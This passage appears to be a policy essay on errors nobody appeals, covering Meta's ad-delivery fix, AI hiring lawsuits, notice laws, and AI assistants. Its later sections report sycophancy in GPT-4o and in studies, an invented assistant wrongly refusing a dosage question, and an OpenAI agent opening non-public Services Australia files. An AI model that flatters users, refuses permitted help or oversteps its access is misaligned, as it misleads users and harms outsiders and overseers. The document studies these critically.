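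Imana and colleagues tested the system in their 2025 study by running six ads with and without it, 36 pairs in all. The system worked by its own measure. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without it and below 10% in all 18 with it. But the ads also reached about 10% fewer people for the same money, and the cost per person reached rose about 12%. In four of the six comparisons for one ad, both groups saw less of it with the system, so the system narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people.

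The settlement's measure has other weaknesses. It counts showings, not people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as balanced. It also counts each ad equally, however many times it is shown. Among nearly 33,000 American political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of all showings. Meta could therefore leave the largest ads skewed and still meet the target for race. The researchers did not claim that Meta had done this, but they noted that the reviewer relies on totals from Meta and could not easily tell.

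Meta extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, without the targets. Imana and colleagues declared an ad for a hair product as a housing ad, then as a job ad, then as a credit ad. When it was declared as a housing ad, its audience was 43–44% Black, close to the balance the system was meant to reach. When it was declared as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, not far from the 60–65% with the system off. This was one ad, shown to three audiences, and it did not advertise a job, so it is weak evidence about job ads in general, but it suggests that the system does much less where nobody has set a target.

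### Rejected applicants who do not know about the score

People who are turned down for a job usually find out eventually, but they seldom learn whether a person read their application. Many large employers use software that scores or ranks applicants, and a recruiter may look only at the top of the list.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that software used by iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the agency, one applicant discovered this through what was in effect a paired test, when she applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, which Stewart counts as the agency's first settlement over artificial intelligence. He attributes the success to evidence from many applicants' results, because a single rejection would have shown very little.

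Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (*Mobley v. Workday*). He alleged that its screening tools had discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and got none of them.

His run of rejections is suspicious but hard to interpret. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, 100 failures in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time. At a 2% chance, they would happen about 13% of the time. The applications may also not have been independent. If the same program made the same error in scoring him each time, the 100 employers in effect made one decision about him, and he could not tell this from the rejection emails.

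The court has let the case proceed without deciding whether Workday discriminated. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, although it does not hire for them itself. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, so people who had never suspected they were scored could receive a letter about it. On 22 June 2026 Workday also failed to have claims under California law thrown out. The judge found that the company's headquarters in the state gave those claims enough of a basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. As of that ruling, Workday still had to answer the claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

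In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Their complaint is that Eightfold scored them in secret, so they do not have to show that the scores were wrong. The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge* reports that Kistler, who has nearly 20 years' experience in product management, did not get an interview for any of the senior PayPal jobs she applied for, and that Microsoft rejected Bhaumik two days after she applied. The two applicants allege that Eightfold gave each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and that employers often discarded low scorers before a person had looked at them.

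The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress wrote with credit bureaus in mind but which also covers reports on people for employment purposes. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, an employer must tell an applicant that it will obtain one and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy, and she can dispute what is in it. The plaintiffs seek between $100 and $1,000 for each violation under the federal law, and $10,000 under a similar California law. Fixed sums like these matter because an applicant who has never seen her score could hardly prove that it kept her from getting a job.

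Eightfold denies the allegations and says that it uses only what applicants submit and what employers share, not social media. It may also argue that it isn't a reporting agency. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, an opinion article, argues that a company selling software is not like a credit bureau selling files on people, and that legislators should decide how to regulate it. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) points to the act's wording, which covers companies that assemble information "for the purpose of providing consumer reports to third parties". But Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* reports that the federal consumer finance agency said in 2024 that algorithmic hiring scores probably are consumer reports, guidance the Trump administration later withdrew. At the end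 of February 2026 the case was pending in a California state court, which had not yet decided whether the act applies.

### What sets off a right to notice

Notice laws have different triggers, and the trigger determines which errors people can discover. The table shows how four sets of rules apply to people whom appeals tend to miss.

| Rule | What triggers it | Person never shown an ad | Person wrongly favored | Third party |
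|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit reporting and lending law | A refusal or worse terms | No | No reasons given | No |
| GDPR, automated decisions | A fully automated decision with a significant effect | Possibly | Yes, but no motive to use it | No |
| EU AI Act, duty to inform | Use of a high-risk system in a decision about someone | Possibly | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, right to explanation | A decision that the person considers harmful | Only if she finds out | No | No |
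| Colorado's 2024 act | Use of a system in an important decision; reasons and appeal only after a bad outcome | Unclear | First notice only | No |

**US adverse action notices.** Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender, insurer or employer that turns someone down because of a consumer report must tell her, name the agency that supplied the report and explain that she can dispute it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants the outcome, normally within 30 days, and to give specific reasons for a refusal, either up front or on request. Both laws give strong rights to people who apply and are refused. An applicant who gets a loan because her file contains someone else's good repayment record learns only that the lender approved it. These notices don't reach Maria either, because she never applied and so was never refused.

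A right to see one's own file would also not catch errors in other people's files. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the employer interviews the top 20, and the software misreads one candidate's résumé and raises her score from 3.1 to 4.6. She enters the top 20, and the applicant who was 20th falls to 21st. He could obtain his own report, check every line and find no mistake. The only mistake is in her report, which he has no right to see and which she is happy with.

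Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The company must also disclose that it makes such decisions and give meaningful information about the logic. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so the article covers fully automatic rejections. It also covers some scores, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Applicants scored by a system like Eightfold's might therefore have a clearer argument in Europe than in California. But the article does not apply if a recruiter really weighs the score alongside other evidence.

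The rule does not depend on a bad outcome, so a man wrongly favored by software has the same right to contest the decision as a woman wrongly refused, though he will not use it. It is uncertain whether the rule covers Maria, because European data protection authorities have advised that most targeted advertising does not affect people significantly, while accepting that some may. A job ad is more likely to qualify than a shoe ad, but no one has to tell her individually about the auction. She can ask Meta what data it holds on her without waiting for a decision, but something would have to prompt her to ask.

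The EU AI Act lists AI systems used for recruitment as high-risk, including those that place targeted job ads. An organization that uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them that it does. This duty is broader than an adverse action notice because it covers successful applicants as well as rejected ones. It is unclear how the duty applies to job ads. The people subject to the system presumably include those who are never shown the ad, but the employer doesn't know who they are, and the platform that does know may not count as the user of the system.

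An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed systems, including the duty to inform, until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in another chapter, which generally applied from 2 August 2026. Under this right, a person can get an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them were also postponed, it will probably be of little use to job applicants before December 2027.

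In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. As passed, it required organizations to tell people before using a high-risk system as a substantial factor in such a decision. After an adverse decision, the organization had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Everyone would therefore learn of the system, but only people who received an adverse decision could appeal, and only the state attorney general could enforce the law. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated a narrower replacement, so the current text may differ.

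None of these rules requires an institution to notify third parties. That is understandable, since an institution can easily write to an applicant but often cannot tell who else its decision will affect.

### Complaints by people who are not the subject

The successful challenges to job ads came from outsiders, and several laws allow such challenges. The Dutch and French bodies accepted complaints from associations that had lost nothing themselves. The GDPR lets people authorize a nonprofit to complain for them and allows member states to let nonprofits act without that authorization. The AI Act goes further and lets any person or organization with grounds to suspect a violation complain to the supervising authority. In the United States, courts have long recognized that people who pose as home seekers to test for discrimination can sue under the Fair Housing Act, and agencies such as the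 EEOC can open cases themselves.

A user can occasionally sue over ads she never received. Samantha Liapes sued Facebook, claiming that it withheld insurance ads from women and older people. A California appeals court ruled that the platform was not immune and that her claims about its targeting and delivery tools could go ahead, according to the ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules that Meta Can't Evade Liability*. The court found her allegations sufficient but did not decide whether they were true. Such a claim also depends on someone having already shown that the tools can treat groups differently.

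Outsiders can complain only about what they can test. Anyone can buy a $20 Facebook ad and get a report on who saw it, but outsiders can't get a similar report on the people a hiring program ranked at the bottom. New York City makes some of this information public by requiring employers to commission a yearly bias audit of such programs and publish a summary. Vendors' own claims can't replace these audits. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites an earlier review of 18 companies selling hiring assessments, which found that they varied widely in how, and how well, they validated their products.

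Comparing groups catches some favorable errors along with the adverse ones, because a job ad shown to too few women is shown to too many men. It misses errors spread evenly across groups. A hiring score that was pure noise would treat men and women, and old and young, alike, so it would pass a bias audit while rejecting good applicants. Detecting this would require checking how the people hired did and, harder still, estimating how the rejected applicants would have done.

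### The case against notice for every automated choice

The strongest objection to notifying people is the number of notices, and for ads it is close to decisive. If Maria sees 50 ads a day and 1,000 ads compete for each space, the platform decides almost 50,000 times a day not to show her an ad. Even if only ten of each thousand were job ads, it would have to send her up to 500 notices a day. A useful notice would also have to describe the job she wasn't shown, so the platform might as well show her the ad.

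The objection is much weaker for hiring scores. The employer already writes to the people it rejects, and it could add a sentence telling them that software ranked their application, and whose software it was, at almost no cost per applicant.

Companies also invoke trade secrets. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes delivery algorithms as each platform's closely guarded "secret sauce", because the business depends on them. Explaining scores in detail would also help applicants game them. According to a survey quoted in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), some European courts put explanation first, while others protect intellectual property and business secrets. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a credit scoring case that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides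 what the person may see. These concerns don't justify hiding the existence of a score, because disclosing it doesn't reveal how the software works.

The third objection is that most recipients could do nothing with the information. Stewart gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She can't check it, test what would change it or compare herself with anyone else, so she is no better able to contest it. Applicants would also soon skim past a standard sentence about software, as they do with cookie banners. The objection is a good argument against notices that contain only a number, but a weaker one against giving people the underlying data, since an applicant can see at once that her last job is missing from a profile.

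A bare notice can also help people other than its recipient. If every rejection email named the vendor, a lawyer with 30 clients could notice that the same program had turned them all down. Mobley had to infer that the same program was involved in his rejections. The lawyers for the Dutch students might also have noticed a common pattern much sooner if their clients had known about the profile.

For job ads, letting people see the ads would help more than telling them a decision was made. Ali and colleagues compared Facebook with newspapers. A woman could always pick up a trade magazine aimed at men and read its job pages, but on Facebook she can't easily see what other people see. Meta has a library of ads, including job ads, that anyone can search. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users turn off relevance predictions for jobs, housing and credit while keeping them for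 products such as shoes. If Maria was already looking for a job, either the library or this setting would help her, and no one would have to show that the platform had wronged her. Someone who isn't looking, but would have applied if the ad had appeared, can benefit only from changes to how the platform delivers ads.

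## AI assistants and agents: answers that please the user and harm to others

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude reply to whatever people type, from homework questions to accounts of a divorce. Users see the reply at once, unlike Maria, who never learns that an auction took place. Nobody can appeal a reply, and the nearest equivalents are clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button underneath it or complaining to the company or in public.

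Four invented examples show which errors these buttons record. Paula asks how much cough medicine she can safely take, and the assistant refuses to discuss medicines. Viktor wants to put his savings into a restaurant, and the assistant praises his plan even though the takings would not cover the rent. The assistant correctly tells Irene that her landlord may keep part of her deposit. Sam asks for a message that will make his ex-wife afraid of losing their children, and the assistant writes it.

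| User | Is the reply an error? | Whom it harms | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | Yes, a wrong refusal | Paula, who knows it | Thumbs-down |
| Viktor | Yes, a flattering falsehood | Viktor, who doesn't know yet | Thumbs-up |
| Irene | No | Nobody | Perhaps thumbs-down |
| Sam | Yes, help with intimidation | His ex-wife, who isn't there | Thumbs-up |

Paula is like the woman with the swapped scan, because she knows what she needed and did not get it. Irene is like the correctly refused claimants who appeal anyway. Viktor is harder to classify because his answer feels like a favorable error, but he is the person it will hurt. He approves of it only because he hasn't done the calculations yet. Sam simply got a useful answer.

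### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

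OpenAI trains such a model in stages. It starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of good replies. Next, the model writes replies to many prompts, and OpenAI scores each reply with several *reward signals*, which measure whether it is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it, among other things. The training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

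The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the model writes Viktor two replies, one candid and one flattering. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, because the flattering one ignores the rent. A signal based on users' clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show that changing the weights alone can reverse the result,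 even if every user rated honestly.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The model generally did well on prepared sets of questions. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Some staff experts who talked to the model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

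OpenAI launched on the strength of favorable numbers despite a few experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on users' approval, the same kind of evidence that had helped cause it. The experts' work was closer to sample review, and they judged the replies by what OpenAI wanted the model to be like.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night the company changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

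User complaints helped bring about the rollback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes a public controversy over the new tone. A person writing on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and a lack of accountability. Flattery can therefore draw complaints, and in this case they came quickly. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly explains why people in the A/B test had not objected. The company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may be pleased when ChatGPT first calls an idea brilliant and become suspicious only after the tenth time, so a rating of a single reply can record the pleasure but miss the later suspicion.

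OpenAI had not told users about the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it gave few details in its release notes. Users had to work out for themselves that their assistant had changed character over a weekend. The company promised to announce even subtle updates, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B test results look good.

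### Experiments on replies that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether flattery by AI models does harm. They first found that, across about 11,600 prompts, 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The set included only cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking, and the models took that person's side in 51% of them.

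Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their imagined behavior. In the third, 800 people chatted with an assistant for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. Cheng and colleagues had set the assistant to either side with them or find fault with them. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how the answers differed between those who received endorsement and those who received criticism.

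| | Imagined quarrel, 804 people | Imagined quarrel, 801 people | Own quarrel, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt "in the right" | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Among those whose actions the assistant had criticized, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose actions it had endorsed. The assistant's endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person.

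Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality. They reported 6–9% more trust in the assistant in the first and third experiments, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. Participants rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Participants who were endorsed often praised the assistant as "objective" or "fair". In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants used such words about as often for the endorsing version as for the critical one. These users had not "named" the injury, in the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, and they thought they had received a neutral opinion.

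The endorsing replies in the imagined quarrels came from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which preceded the update that OpenAI withdrew by five months. Such replies were ordinary and had caused no public protest.

Some of the participants' preference for the agreeable assistant may be dislike of the critical one, because the comparison had no neutral version. According to the preprint, the live assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral version, which they attribute partly to people's tendency to read neutral replies as support. In the third experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault in the real quarrels. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical assistant was mistaken and deserved their low ratings. The imagined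 quarrels are better evidence that people reward errors, because the forum had blamed the person whose part they were playing. All three experiments measured participants' intentions immediately afterward, and none followed up to see who apologized.

### When users mark flattery down

Two later studies used more than two kinds of reply, and both suggest that flattery improves people's view of an assistant only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people rate replies to descriptions of quarrels. The replies were written at five levels, from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to effusive. Trust in the assistant and its perceived competence first rose as the replies became more supportive, then fell.

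This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared one supportive reply with one critical reply and so couldn't have detected a peak between them. It also fits the events of April 2025, when users protested that the praise had become absurd. But Yu and Rau also asked participants, about every reply, whether the assistant was siding with them just to please them and whether its praise seemed exaggerated. Those questions may have made participants warier than Viktor, who isn't asked them before he clicks.

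Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, took a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, and gave it different standing instructions. One version was to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was to be mildly flattering, one was to flatter heavily, and one had no special instructions. On standard tests, three of the versions scored as follows:

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Gave a correct answer when the user kept disputing it |
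|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Heavy flattery | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one user study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the version with no special instructions.

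People thus rated the assistant lower for disagreeing but not detectably higher for extra flattery. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their tasks also seldom tested the assistant's factual accuracy. People chatting about a four-day week had little chance to discover that the flattering assistant would abandon nine out of ten correct answers under pressure, so their ratings could not reflect it. Most users of real assistants are in the same position, since they rarely ask questions they already know the answer to.

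The same experiments also count against the more pessimistic reading of Cheng and colleagues. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with either version, and their final emails were equally good, but the accurate version made people more likely to lose some confidence in their views. The results may differ because flattery has less effect in a short conversation about plastic bags than in one about a quarrel with a sister.

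The two studies suggest that a company that followed its ratings would back away from praise so heavy that users notice, as OpenAI did, but would have little reason to make its model more candid than the ordinary version. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary model already gave way to pressure on a large share of questions.

### Conversations that users liked and some regretted

Laboratory participants know that they are in a study. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, using software that classifies conversations and summarizes them in groups. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs about reality, or in which users left moral judgments to the assistant or had it make decisions that should express their own values.

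Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some of these conversations, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, the users or people's trust in AI.

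Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average for all three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program of the sort companies train to predict which replies people will prefer. Although its training aimed for helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

These results don't prove that users approved of harm. The software flagged potential for harm, and few conversations show what the person did next. People who click a rating button are also self-selected. Some users may want someone else to decide, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

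But the harm was visible in some conversations. Users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could regret it only after seeing how the message had turned out. A refused disability claimant has 60 days to request a review, whereas most people presumably rate a reply within moments of reading it, if they rate it at all. A thumbs-up then stays in the data unless the user goes back to change it.

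### People who are not in the conversation

In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, the assistant confidently called a user's partner or relative "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and advised the user what to do about the relationship. It had heard only the user's side. The person it described did not know about the conversation and could not correct the account. If the user left as a result, that person would probably never learn why.

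Some of those verdicts will have been right. A woman who describes being hit and asks whether this is normal needs a plain answer, and an assistant that always called for balance would fail her. But a reviewer can't tell her case from that of a man with a grievance, because the transcript contains only the account that the assistant had. Reviewing a sample of transcripts can catch Viktor's error, since anyone can check the rent, but it can't establish what happened in someone else's home. The experiments don't fill this gap either, because Cheng and colleagues questioned only one party to each quarrel.

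### The Medicare portal

An AI *agent* carries out a task in steps, for example by visiting websites and running programs, so it can harm an outsider directly. In June 2026, an agent used inside OpenAI to research public medical spending opened non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, a government agency. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

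Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government later gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address where the public can report security problems |
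| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the event. For at least the last 29 of those days, the company knew about the event but had not told the agency. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had taken "way too long".

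According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI later said that its models "took actions we did not intend". It acknowledged activity involving several Australian government websites and services, and said its review had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The article also reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

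Services Australia had good reason to complain in June but did not know it. The notice laws that protect job applicants would not have helped, because OpenAI had made no decision about the agency. A user's rating would not have helped either, because whoever gives an agent a research task judges the finished research by whether it answers the question. Figures from files the agent should not have opened might even make the research look more thorough.

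OpenAI found the incident by reviewing its own records, which deserves some credit. But OpenAI had also caused the error, and it decided when and how to tell Services Australia. Unlike a woman who is never shown a job ad, Services Australia had a way to discover the error itself, because the agent had used its website and better monitoring there might have revealed the intrusion in June. A small charity with a website and no security staff would have depended entirely on OpenAI's email.

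### How a rating differs from an appeal

Clicking thumbs-down does not request a review or give the user a right to one. If Paula clicks it, no reviewer decides whether the refusal was justified. Her click is combined with a very large number of others, and together they may affect how a later model answers other people. The lack of review harms her less than it would harm a disability claimant, because she can rephrase the question, try another assistant or ask a pharmacist, while the claimant has only one agency to turn to.

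Satisfied users can contribute to further errors, unlike the man with the swapped scan. Viktor clicks thumbs-up, and if the company trains on his click, the next person with a bad business plan is a little more likely to be told it is good. Appeals leave favorable errors in place, but ratings can also make them more common. Masur's patent rule drifted over a long series of court decisions by sympathetic judges, while OpenAI's change of weights took effect in a single update.

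An appeal also requires a standard that the reviewer can apply, such as the statutory definition of disability, and there is none for much of what people ask an assistant. A person who has just lost her job may want comfort tonight and a hard look at her finances next week. Yu and Rau stress that validation is not a fault in itself, and a company that disregards what users say they like replaces their idea of their own good with its own. That objection is fair when the user knows what she is getting and no one else is affected. It does not apply to Viktor, who asked whether his plan was sound and would have wanted to know about the rent.

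Cheng and colleagues want regulators to be able to require audits of a model's behavior before release, which would not depend on what users notice or enjoy. Such audits require reading a great many replies, and companies will want to use other models for this. Yu and Rau tried this with four models. The models ranked the five levels of flattery in the same order as people did, but their scores differed from people's. An auditor could therefore use them to check whether an update was more sycophantic than the last one, but would still need people to decide how much was too much.

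Sam's approval has no bearing on whether the assistant should have written his message, because the message was meant to hurt someone else. His ex-wife could complain to the company, but she would first have to suspect that software wrote the message and guess which company made the software. The only record of what Sam asked for is in his account.
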